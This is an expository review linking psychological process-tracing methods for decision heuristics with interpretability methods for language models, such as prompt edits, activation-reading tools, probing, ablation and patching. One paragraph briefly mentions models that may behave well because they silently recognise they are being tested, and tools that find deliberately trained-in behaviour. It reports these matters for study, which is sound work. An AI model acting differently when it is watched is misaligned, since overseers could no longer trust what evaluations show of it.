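For these evaluations, they turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the rest. The gap between these thresholds makes it less likely that chance variation will produce a wrong label. If a behaviour occurs half of the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50.

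False claims are not easy to spot, because each comes from an edit that the agent had thought worth testing. Three filters then remove unsuitable claims:

- A judge keeps only claims with a concrete mechanism. This excludes cases where almost any rewording changes the response, such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna.
- An agent recreates each edit from its description and keeps the claim only if the result is the same. About 90% of claims pass.
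- A judge that doesn't know the results removes edits that changed more than one thing, which can easily happen in a long prompt. About 90% pass this filter too.

An edit described as "remove this character from the story" can be made in many ways, so the second filter guards against effects that depend on one exact wording. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

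Karvonen and colleagues also used such claims to train models to predict how edits would change their own responses. The models improved on new conversations and on planted hints, which the training had not included. The training transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts found, but it taught the models to answer yes-or-no questions about edits, not to write more faithful reasoning. A different model trained on the same data predicted the edits just as well, so the results gave no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own workings. Psychologists also question whether people's verbal reports reflect such access.

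### Can activation-reading tools predict the effect of an edit?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools could help predict the effect of a prompt edit without running the edited prompt. The tools interpret activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

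Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

None of the tools improved the scores. With Gemma as the model under study, Opus scored .814 from the conversation alone, .810 with the oracle, .808 with the natural-language autoencoder and .812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with both autoencoders.

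The tools usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals without being told which streamer, and filled in "xqc", a default value elsewhere in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had come up with a well-known name. Without the tool, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

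Karvonen and colleagues list several limits to this result. All three tools only read activations, but the missing connection may lie in the network's weights or circuits. Better tools, or better ways of using them, might also find it. The researchers excluded methods that change activations because these would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

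The test also covers only behaviour whose cause a clean prompt edit can reveal. Interpretability tools matter most where no such edit exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviour deliberately trained into a model, probably because that training leaves unusual concepts in the activations. The result therefore counts only against using these tools to identify which part of an ordinary prompt caused a response.

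### Surface cues in reward models

Prompt edits can also help reduce reliance on unwanted cues. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or better formatted, the reward model may learn to favour length or formatting.

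Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test whether a reward model relies on surface features by changing the preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone, for example, while trying to preserve its content. They then measure the change in the margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, so the margin is .5. If plainer formatting lowers the preferred answer's score to 1.3, the margin falls by .7 to −.2, and the reward model now favours the rejected answer.

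Pairs with large shifts or reversed preferences receive less weight during training. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Choosing between two answers at random would score 50%, so the smaller model seems to have become less misled by surface cues but was still no better than guessing on these items.

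The edits have to reflect what the model has learned so far. When Liu, Miao and colleagues measured the shifts only once, before training, accuracy on the hard items fell to 38.5%. They also acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information. Clear formatting, for example, can improve an answer, in which case a lower score for the plain version is not a mistake.

### Averaging over edits at test time

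Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, remove the effect of an unwanted cue without retraining the model. They use another model to create a version of the input for each value of the cue, then average the predictions:

Prediction = Σ wₛ × f(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the version in which the cue has value s, f is the model's output and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose a model uses a biography to estimate the probability that someone is a surgeon. The estimate is .90 when the names and pronouns are male and .60 when they are female. With equal weights, the averaged prediction is .75 for both versions, so the person's gender no longer affects it.

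Equal weights can still give the wrong probability, because the best weights depend on how often each gender appeared with similar biographies in the training data, which users normally can't see. But Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights rank people in the best possible order if gender shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount in every biography. They also estimate better weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text, and use equal weights if diagnostic checks suggest the estimates are unreliable.

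On two text-classification benchmarks with six language models, this approach did better than other test-time methods. It often did nearly as well as further training on data in which the cue was uninformative. But users must know which cue to remove, and the edits must leave everything else that matters unchanged.

### From an input to a computation

Averaging removes the effect of gender without showing how the model uses it. A prompt edit shows that an input matters, but not how the model processes it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define their explanations as claims about the model's behaviour, not its internal workings.

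More than one computation could explain the errors about randomNum. Gemma might add up evidence from each name and make the mistake when the total passes a threshold, which usually takes both "max" and "min". Or it might recognise "max" and "min" as a familiar pair and give neither name any weight alone. Changing the names to "upper" and "min" could help distinguish these. Gemma should still make many errors if it adds up evidence, but few if it relies on recognising a familiar pair.

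More edits can therefore rule out some computations, but they can't distinguish between computations that give the same output for every prompt. Similarly, choices between options can't show whether a model used take-the-best or a weighted sum whose weights fall steeply enough, because both methods always make the same choices.

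## How psychologists trace the heuristics people use

When two rules lead to the same choices, psychologists look for differences in what happens before the choice. They record which facts people look up, where their eyes rest, how long they take and what they say while deciding. Most studies still begin with the choices, which are easy to collect and often eliminate some of the possible rules.

### Inferring a rule from choices

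In 2003 Bröder and Schiffer proposed a method for working out which rule most probably produced a person's choices. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, explains how it works. The experimenter lists the candidate rules, derives what each predicts for several types of item, and presents each type many times. The method assumes that a person follows one rule throughout and slips at a constant rate. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of the observed choices if the person was using it:

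L = Π C(nⱼ, kⱼ) × (1 − ε)^kⱼ × ε^(nⱼ − kⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of items of type j, kⱼ is the number of choices on them that fit the rule, and ε is the error rate. C(nⱼ, kⱼ) is the number of ways to pick kⱼ items out of nⱼ, and Π is the product over all types. Where a rule leaves the person to guess, ε is .5.

Suppose someone makes ten choices on diagnostic items for which rules A and B always pick opposite options, and seven choices fit rule A. If people slip 20% of the time, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

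(.8⁷ × .2³) / (.8³ × .2⁷) = (.8/.2)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256

The choices favour rule A by 256 to 1, even though three out of ten contradict it.

Much of this strength comes from knowing the error rate. If we instead fit the error rate separately for each rule, up to a limit of 50%, rule A gets 30%, rule B gets 50%, and the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1. Without the limit, the rules would tie, because someone who uses B and slips 70% of the time behaves like someone who uses A and slips 30% of the time. Items on which the rules agree help us estimate the error rate, because a choice that breaks both rules must be a slip. If the same person also answered ten of those items and slipped on two, the ratio would rise to about 12 to 1. An experiment made up entirely of diagnostic items is therefore not ideal.

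The method can only compare the rules on the experimenter's list, and Glöckner recommends always including random guessing among them. He also points out that the estimated share of people using take-the-best is an upper limit, because a weighted sum with steep enough weights makes the same choices. Heck (2017) classified 104 people, who each made 40 choices on every type of item, and found that only 9% fitted take-the-best, while about 78% fitted a weighted-additive rule. Both figures combine a version of the rule with constant errors and a probabilistic version.

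Even a rule that fits every choice may not describe how the person decided. Psychologists have long used regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best predicts someone's judgements. In 1960 Hoffman warned that such an equation can reproduce a clinician's judgements without describing the mental steps behind them. He called these models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy for crystals with the same chemical composition but different structures.

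### Watching people look up cues

Process tracing means recording what happens before a decision. In the 1970s Payne used information boards, on which people opened envelopes or turned over cards to learn about each option. He later worked with Bettman and Johnson on Mouselab, which moves the board to a computer screen. Each option has a row of closed boxes, one for each cue, and a box stays open only while the cursor is on it. The program records which boxes people open, in what order and for how long.

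Someone who uses take-the-best should open the most valid cue for both options, move to the next cue only if they tie, and stop at the first cue that discriminates. Someone who uses a weighted sum should open every box, usually finishing one option before starting on the other. The Payne index summarises the direction of search:

Payne index = (moves within an option − moves within a cue) / (moves within an option + moves within a cue)

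The index runs from −1 for a search that goes entirely cue by cue to +1 for one that goes entirely option by option. Suppose options X and Y tie on cue 1 and differ on cue 2. A person using take-the-best opens cue 1 for X, cue 1 for Y, cue 2 for Y and cue 2 for X. Two of the three moves stay on the same cue and one stays on the same option, so the index is (1 − 2)/3, or −.33. A person who opens three cues for X and then the same cues in reverse order for Y makes four moves within an option and one within a cue, so the index is (4 − 1)/5, or .60.

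Moves that change both the cue and the option do not count. If the first person had moved from cue 1 for Y to cue 2 for X, the index would have been −1, even though the rule and the boxes would have been the same.

The index also depends on the shape of the table. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models*, describe Böckenholt and Hynan's objection that it does not correct for the number of options and cues. With two options and six cues, for example, every box has five others in the same option and only one on the same cue. A person who opened boxes at random would score about (5 − 1)/6, or .67, and would seem to be searching option by option. Böckenholt and Hynan proposed a corrected index in 1994.

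Search direction narrows down the candidate heuristics but doesn't identify a single one, because several of them compare options one cue at a time. Elimination by aspects, for example, discards options that fall short on one cue and then moves to another.

### Eye movements, response times and spoken thoughts

Eye trackers follow a reflection from the surface of the eye, some more than 1,000 times a second. They record fixations, where the gaze rests on one spot, and the jumps between them. The experimenter doesn't have to hide any information, so people can see all of it at once. However, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) note in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks* that eye-tracking studies mostly kept the older design, with cues laid out in a table.

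Response times can help tell apart two rules that predict the same choice but reach it by different steps, as Gaissmaier, Fific and Rieskamp (2011) argue in *Analyzing response times to understand decision processes*. Take-the-best should take longer when the first cues tie and the person has to check more. A weighted sum uses every cue each time, so its response times should not depend on which cue discriminates first. Both predictions assume that people process cues one after another, so they may fail if the brain can handle many cues at once, because using more cues then need not take longer.

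Psychologists usually collect verbal protocols by asking people to think aloud while they decide. Ericsson and Simon recommended training people on unrelated tasks first and reminding them to keep talking, but not asking them to explain themselves, because an explanation may contain reasons that played no part in the decision. People may also be unwilling or unable to report what influenced them.

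The table compares what the two rules predict for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Take-the-best | Weighted-additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | Most valid cue first, then stop at the first that discriminates | All cues, usually one option at a time |
| Eye movements | Mainly between options, on the most valid cues | Spread across all cues |
| Response time | Longer when the first cues tie | Same for any pattern of cues |
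| Confidence | Higher when the deciding cue is more valid | Higher when the sums are further apart |
| Spoken thoughts | One deciding cue | Several cues weighed against each other |

Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. In 1983, Russo and Dosher found cue-by-cue comparisons in about half of people's eye-movement patterns but in more than two-thirds of their verbal reports. This may be because a single deciding reason is easier to put into words than a trade-off.

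### People who keep buying information

Take-the-best predicts that people will stop searching as soon as they find a cue that discriminates between the options. Newell and Shanks (2003) tested this in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* by charging for information. Participants chose which of two fictional companies had the more profitable shares. Four yes-or-no cues, such as whether a company had financial reserves, had validities of .80, .75, .70 and .69. After 60 practice trials with all the cues visible, each person made 120 choices in which they could reveal a cue for both companies by paying 1p.

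The last column shows how often people did so anyway, as a share of the trials on which they bought anything.

| Experiment | People | Prize for a correct choice | Order of cue validities | Trials with unneeded purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low relative cost | 8 | 10p | Learned from practice | 64% |
| 1, high relative cost | 8 | 5p | Learned from practice | 15% |
| 2 | 12 | 5p | Given as a hint | 44% |
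| 3 | 24 | 5p | Given as a hint | 25% |

The 15% figure overstates how common take-the-best was. Two of the eight people in that group bought nothing on most trials and guessed, and several others bought cues in the wrong order. Only one of the 16 people in the first experiment followed take-the-best's rules for both searching and stopping, apart from swapping the two cues with almost equal validities.

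In the first two experiments, chance partly determined which share did better, so a company with a "yes" on every cue sometimes did worse than one with a "no" on every cue. Some participants said this made them want more evidence, which was expensive. In the second experiment, people whose behaviour fitted take-the-best earned £4.60 on average, compared with £3.56 for the others.

Newell and Shanks removed chance from the third experiment and report that 75% of participants adhered to take-the-best. This figure appears to refer to 12 of the 16 people who searched in order of validity and also ranked the cues correctly afterwards, and one of those 12 guessed without buying anything on 86% of trials. Of all 24 participants, 11 (46%) searched in order of validity, ranked the cues correctly, usually bought something and kept unneeded purchases below 20%.

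People may also buy a cue for reassurance and then ignore it. Newell and Shanks reply that people have no reason to pay for information they don't intend to use. Choices on the eight of 120 comparisons where take-the-best picked the wrong share offer a further check. Participants in the third experiment departed from take-the-best 19% of the time on these comparisons, not far below the 25% of trials with unneeded purchases. This suggests that people often used the extra cues, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different trials and some departures may have been guesses.

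In questionnaires after the second and third experiments, 31 of 36 participants correctly reported whether their behaviour had mostly fitted take-the-best. However, buying a cue is a deliberate act that people can easily remember, and they may know much less about how they weighed the cues they bought.

### Search data against the priority heuristic

The priority heuristic correctly predicted many choices between gambles, but Jekel and colleagues noted that it often made the same predictions as its rival. For gambles with prizes, it compares the worst outcomes, then their probabilities, then the best outcomes, stopping early if the worst outcomes or their probabilities differ enough. Like take-the-best, it therefore predicts which information people will look at and when they will stop.

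In *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008), Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen used these steps to predict how people would search for information, and tested the predictions by hiding the outcomes and probabilities in boxes. People who use the heuristic should mostly compare the same feature across the two gambles, such as their worst outcomes. People who weight each outcome by its probability should often move between an outcome and its probability.

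Participants often made this second kind of move, which the priority heuristic could not explain. The heuristic did explain some of the differences in how much attention participants paid to the various outcomes.

In *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig defended the heuristic they had proposed two years earlier, pointing out that only three of the 28 tests had gone significantly against it. But they agreed that one of those three, the test of moves between outcomes and probabilities, mattered more than the others. The other 25 tests didn't necessarily support the heuristic, because they may have been inconclusive.

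Their better argument is that Johnson and colleagues set the benchmark too low. Johnson and colleagues divided the number of moves between an outcome and its probability by the number of moves within one feature, and took a ratio above 1 as evidence that people evaluated one gamble at a time. For gambles with two outcomes, however, evaluating one gamble at a time should produce a ratio of 4, and comparing feature by feature a ratio of .5. If half of the participants did each, their average ratio would be (4 + .5)/2, or 2.25. An average between 1 and 2.25 could therefore come from a group in which most people compared features.

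This threshold applies only if researchers calculate each person's ratio and then average the ratios. If they first add up everyone's moves, an even split between the two strategies gives (4 + 2)/(1 + 4), or 1.2. A ratio of 2 would then suggest that most people evaluated one gamble at a time, whereas an average of 2 across individual ratios would suggest that most used the other strategy.

People may also read all the information before they start to choose. Brandstätter and colleagues calculated the total number of moves for someone who reads both gambles in full and then applies a strategy. Moves between outcomes and probabilities should make up 42–50% of the total for the priority heuristic and 57% for a strategy that weights outcomes by probability. Counting the initial reading therefore removes most of the difference between the strategies, and Mouselab does not clearly show when reading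 ends and choosing begins.

Evidence from choices avoids this problem. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the priority heuristic's three features independently and found no support for the heuristic. It also performed weakly on problems chosen to separate it from its rivals. The priority heuristic is therefore unlikely to be a general account of how people choose between gambles, although some people may use it some of the time.

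### Recognition and further knowledge

The recognition heuristic applies when a person has heard of only one of two options. Someone using it picks the option they recognise and ignores everything else they know. For example, if they use the heuristic, a person who has heard of Munich but not Herne will judge Munich to be larger without considering its airport or its football team.

Researchers often measured use of the recognition heuristic by the share of choices that agreed with it. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010), in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled*, object that this measure does not separate recognition from other knowledge. People who recognise a city often know something else about it that suggests it is large. They may pick Munich because of its airport, and the choice will still count as use of the heuristic.

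Hilbig and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates how often people rely on recognition alone. It uses the fact that people with further knowledge should sometimes realise that the city they recognise is the smaller one. If r is the probability of using recognition alone and b is the probability that further knowledge gives the right answer, then

P(choose the recognised city when it is larger) = r + (1 − r) × b

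P(choose the recognised city when it is smaller) = r + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − r) × (2b − 1). Someone who always used recognition alone would choose the recognised city equally often in both cases, so the difference would be zero.

Suppose a person chooses the recognised city 90% of the time when it is larger and 70% of the time when it is smaller, and the recognised city is larger in 80% of pairs. Their choices agree with the heuristic 86% of the time (.8 × .9 + .2 × .7). Adding the two equations gives 1 + r = .9 + .7, so r is .60. Subtracting them gives .40 × (2b − 1) = .20, so b is .75. This person relies on recognition alone for 60% of the choices, even though 86% agree with the heuristic. Someone with the same b who never relied on recognition alone would still agree with the heuristic 65% of the time (.8 × .75 + .2 × .25).

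The estimate depends on the assumption that further knowledge is equally accurate whether the recognised city is the larger or the smaller one. This could easily be wrong, because most of what people know about a city they recognise may suggest that it is large. Suppose someone never used recognition alone, and their knowledge gave the right answer for 90% of the pairs in which the recognised city was larger but for only 30% of the others. They would also choose the recognised city 90% of the time when it was larger and 70% of the time when it was smaller, and the model would wrongly estimate r as .60. Even if the estimate is wrong, agreement with the heuristic overstates its use whenever other knowledge tends to favour the recognised option.

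People also seem to adjust their use of recognition to its validity. Hilbig and Richter cite experiments in which people stopped relying on recognition when it was not a valid cue. They note that defenders of the heuristic had dismissed some unfavourable experiments because recognition's validity was low or unknown. Whether those experiments count against the heuristic depends on whether it is meant to describe all judgements between a recognised and an unrecognised option, or only those where recognition is useful.

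### When the display changes the strategy

Glöckner and Betsch argued in 2008 that Mouselab's closed boxes may change the behaviour researchers want to observe. Because people can open only one box at a time, they can't make quick comparisons and find it harder to form an overall impression. People who would normally combine many cues intuitively may therefore switch to a simpler, more deliberate strategy.

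Newell and Shanks found some evidence that the display matters. After the third experiment, they gave participants the eight comparisons on which take-the-best was wrong, on paper with all the cues visible. Of the 24 participants, 11 had given the take-the-best answer to all eight on the screen, but only two did on paper. The average number of take-the-best answers fell from 6.5 to about 4.

We can't attribute the change to the closed boxes alone, because the cues on paper were also free and the paper test came last, after people had made 120 choices. Comparing free cues in closed boxes with free cues in a visible table, with the two tests in random order, would isolate the effect of hiding the cues.

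Newell and Shanks draw a different conclusion from the same result. They follow Gigerenzer and Todd in regarding step-by-step search as part of take-the-best, so an experiment that shows all the cues at once is not a fair test of it. On this view, closed boxes create the conditions for which the heuristic was proposed. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different situations. A person comparing two food labels can see every cue at once, while an employer who phones applicants' former managers has to spend time getting each cue. Mouselab models the employer's situation better than the shopper's.

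The price of information also matters. In an earlier experiment by Bröder, 65% of participants fitted take-the-best when information was expensive, compared with about 15% when it was cheap or free. Participants could buy cues only in order of validity, which made take-the-best easier to follow. The share of people who use the heuristic may therefore vary even when the cues and options are the same.

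Eye tracking doesn't require people to open boxes or pay for information, and it may be better suited to studying intuitive decisions. Horstmann and colleagues asked people to decide intuitively or deliberately while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Individual fixations lasted about as long in both conditions, but people who deliberated made more of them, looked at more of the information, and looked at it more often. Looking at a cue doesn't prove that the person used it, however, and people have less reason to be selective when they don't have to pay for each cue.

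### Combining choices, times and confidence

Glöckner's method uses response times and confidence ratings to distinguish between strategies that lead to the same choices. For each strategy, it separately calculates how likely a person's choices, times and ratings are, then multiplies the three results. The method penalizes strategies with more adjustable values, because they can fit almost any data more closely.

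The method can test strategies that do not proceed step by step, such as parallel constraint satisfaction. In this model of intuition, cues and options form a small network and strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one option. In Glöckner's items, the model chooses the same options as the weighted-additive rule, but takes longer when the cues conflict.

The next table shows predictions for three of the six types of item. The four cues have validities of .80, .70, .60 and .55.

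| Item | Take-the-best | Weighted-additive rule | Parallel constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues 1, 2 and 3 favour A, cue 4 favours B | A, fast, confident | A, usual time, confident | A, fast, confident |
| Cue 1 favours A, cues 2, 3 and 4 favour B | A, fast, confident | B, usual time, unsure | B, slow, unsure |
| Cues 1 and 2 tie, cue 3 favours A, cue 4 favours B | A, slow, unsure | A, usual time, unsure | A, fairly slow, unsure |

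Choices on the second item distinguish take-the-best from the other two strategies, but only response times can distinguish the other two from each other. Response times and confidence could also identify a person who uses a weighted sum with weights so steep that it always leads to the same choices as take-the-best. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for instance, the sums are 14 to 1 on the first item and 8 to 7 on the second. This person should be much less confident on the second item, whereas someone using take-the-best should be equally confident on both.

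Glöckner tested the method on simulated people with known strategies, who each answered 60 items. The table shows how often the analysis identified the right strategy when 25% of the choices were errors.

| Simulated strategy | From choices alone | From choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
| Tallying | 79% | 94% |
| Weighted-additive rule or parallel constraint satisfaction | 88% | 96% |
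| Random guessing | 61% | 83% |

The extra measures helped most in identifying people who guessed. From choices alone, the analysis misclassified 30% of them as using tallying, a strategy that also predicted guesses on four of the six item types.

The table treats the weighted-additive rule and parallel constraint satisfaction as one category. Separating them was harder. With 60 items, the analysis separated them acceptably only if the average times and ratings for the most extreme types of item differed by at least one standard deviation. With smaller differences, it usually misclassified parallel constraint satisfaction as the weighted-additive rule. Doubling the number of items helped, but not enough when the difference was only half a standard deviation.

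These simulations also tested the method under favourable conditions, because the simulated people followed exactly the strategies that the analysis considered. Real people may switch between strategies or use one that is missing from the list. They also get faster with practice, so Glöckner recommends presenting the items in a random order and removing the general trend from the response times.

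### Letting a program choose the items

Researchers have recently automated the search for items that separate competing theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system that uses language models to defend two competing theories. The system designs an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, tests people online and rewrites the theory that did worse. It then needs new items, because those that separated the old pair may not separate the new one.

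The system started from take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule and ran ten experiments with 25 people each. The mean squared error between its best theory's predicted shares of choices and the actual shares fell from .093 after the first cycle to .0097 after the fifth. One of the two final theories weights each cue by its validity raised to a power that differs between people. This theory fits well partly because different powers reproduce the choices of tallying, the weighted-additive rule and take-the-best, so its fit is weaker evidence of which steps people follow.

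In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), the same group let the system choose items using simulated participants instead of people. The simulator was Centaur, a language model trained on human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The system's best theory had an error of .021 on ten experiments with real people, compared with .110 for take-the-best and .161 for tallying. The researchers argue that a simulator can be useful for this purpose even if it is often wrong, as long as it correctly predicts the differences that separate the competing theories.

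That theory combines two of the older rules. In this theory, people check cues in order of validity and stop if one difference is large enough, but add up the weighted cues if none is. The theory describes how people search and when they stop, but so far the only evidence for it comes from their choices. An experiment with Mouselab or an eye tracker could test whether people stop looking when one difference is large.

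## Evidence from inside the network compared with human process data

With Mouselab, psychologists can see whether someone stops looking after the first useful cue. A standard neural network receives every cue at once and passes them all through the same layers, so researchers have no search to record. But they can record and change every number the network computes, which lets them measure whether a cue's internal representation affects the output.

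### Counterparts to search, gaze, time and speech

The table pairs each kind of human process data with its nearest counterpart in a network.

| Human method | Nearest counterpart in a network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information search | Blocking a cue inside the network and measuring the effect | The researcher chooses what to block, whereas a person chooses what to look up |
| Eye movements | Attention weights, which set how much information passes from one part of the input to another | Many sets of weights operate in parallel, and a high weight does not prove that a word affected the answer |
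| Response time | The layer at which the answer first becomes readable | Every input passes through every layer, so hard cases take no longer |
| Confidence rating | The probability that the network gives its answer | Networks often give their answers too high a probability |
| Verbal protocol | Reasoning or an explanation that the model writes | The text may describe a method that the model did not use |

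Attention weights are only loosely like a record of gaze, because a person's eyes rest on one spot at a time, while a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a small, 144-head version of GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Of the three heads that most influenced how the model continued such sentences, one gave most weight to the person a stereotype would suggest (here the nurse), one to the words after that person, and one to the other person, so no single "gaze" summarises all three.

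Response time also has only a loose counterpart inside a network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from each layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The classifiers were reliable only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model. To use the layer where the answer becomes readable as a response time, researchers would have to compare it between inputs. Even then, a tie on the first cues may not delay the answer, because a single layer can process many cues at once. For models that reason in writing, the length of the reasoning is a closer match because it varies from problem to problem.

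### Reading a cue from the activations

Researchers use three main methods to study a cue inside a network. The weakest is probing, which trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. Hermann and colleagues used probes to show that CNNs that classified images mostly by texture still contained information about shape.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a network represents shape and how much represents texture. They compared each neuron's responses to pairs of images that shared only a shape or only a texture. If a neuron responds similarly to the same object in two different textures, it carries information about shape. By this measure, shape accounted for 349 of the 2,048 neurons in the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and texture for 692. In a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet,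 where texture does not predict the class, shape accounted for 536 and texture for 477.

Islam and colleagues calculated these figures by adding up the correlations for each cue and converting the totals into shares of the network, so they are not counts of individual shape and texture neurons. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still scored 276 for shape, although it cannot use whole outlines. Most of ResNet-50's 349 may therefore reflect local edges, which, like whole outlines, stay the same when a photograph appears in two textures.

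Islam and colleagues also trained a small read-out module to draw an object's silhouette from a frozen network's activations. They scored the module by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover. The next table gives this score for ResNet-50, averaged over object and background.

| Network | One-layer read-out | Three-layer read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0% | 58.0% |
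| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | 70.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained on silhouettes together with the read-out | 80.2% | 82.2% |

The frozen network came within 2.4 points of one trained for the task when the read-out had three layers, but the gap was 9.6 points when it had one. The larger read-out therefore performed part of the computation itself. This is a general problem with probes, because a powerful probe can compute something that the network does not represent explicitly.

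A probe can read a cue perfectly from a network that does not use that cue to produce its answer. Suppose a network computes one number for a cat's outline and another for its fur, and its last step multiplies the outline number by 0 and the fur number by 1. A probe can still read the outline, but changing the outline number would not change the answer.

Islam and colleagues tried to address this by keeping only the neurons most specific to one cue and training new read-outs on them. In the ImageNet-trained network, read-outs trained on texture neurons performed better than those trained on shape neurons. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network relies more on its texture neurons. But the new read-outs drew silhouettes and labelled pixels, and the test did not use the network's own classification step.

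### Removing a cue from the activations

Ablation is a stronger method because it tests whether removing something from the network changes its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it in *Amnesic Probing* to study how BERT predicts words. They trained a probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. They then removed the direction the probe had used, which is a particular weighted sum of the activations. They repeated this with new probes until no probe could do better than always choosing the most common label.

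Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Removing directions can lower accuracy whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

| Property of the word | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
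| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether it starts a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify fairly well whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information from BERT did not make its word predictions less accurate. The probe identified the broad part of speech only slightly better, yet removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected word prediction. This may help explain why the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions about prompt edits.

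Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries only from the activations that feed BERT's final word prediction, so BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. BERT could also see the words it had to predict, which made the task easy. When they hid the words, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. It fell to 56.9% after they removed information about where phrases start, compared with 57.5% after random removal. For the ends of phrases, the figures were 56.2% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore rely slightly on phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word.

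The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret for a different reason. Removing this information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If the output moves towards the answer for the second input, the inserted activations carry information that affects the answer. Patching usually gives stronger evidence than ablation, which may only show that the network needs a component to work at all.

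Vig and colleagues used patching to study gender stereotypes. They measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" as the next word. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of .14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse but gave that neuron the value it had in the sentence about the man:

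Indirect effect = (ratio after patching / original ratio) − 1

If the patch raises the ratio from .14 to .28, for example, the indirect effect is 1.

In separate experiments on the nurse-and-farmer kind of sentence, patching ten of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. This suggests that a small part of the network is responsible, but some of the other 134 heads may also have had effects that cancelled each other out, since many heads reduced the overall effect.

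The precision of patching also depends on how the two inputs differ. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender associations, but "nurse" is also an occupation. Patching an activation that carries both differences could change the output for either reason. Comparing "man" with "woman" would isolate gender better, just as a good prompt edit changes only one thing.

Patching could also test for something like take-the-best. Suppose cue 1 favours X, cue 2 favours Y, and their weights are 4 and 2. Under a weighted sum, X leads by 2. If a researcher patches in activations from an input where cue 2 favours X, the lead rises to 6. Under take-the-best, cue 1 alone determines the choice, so the patch should have no effect. When the options tie on cue 1, the same patch should affect the output under either rule.

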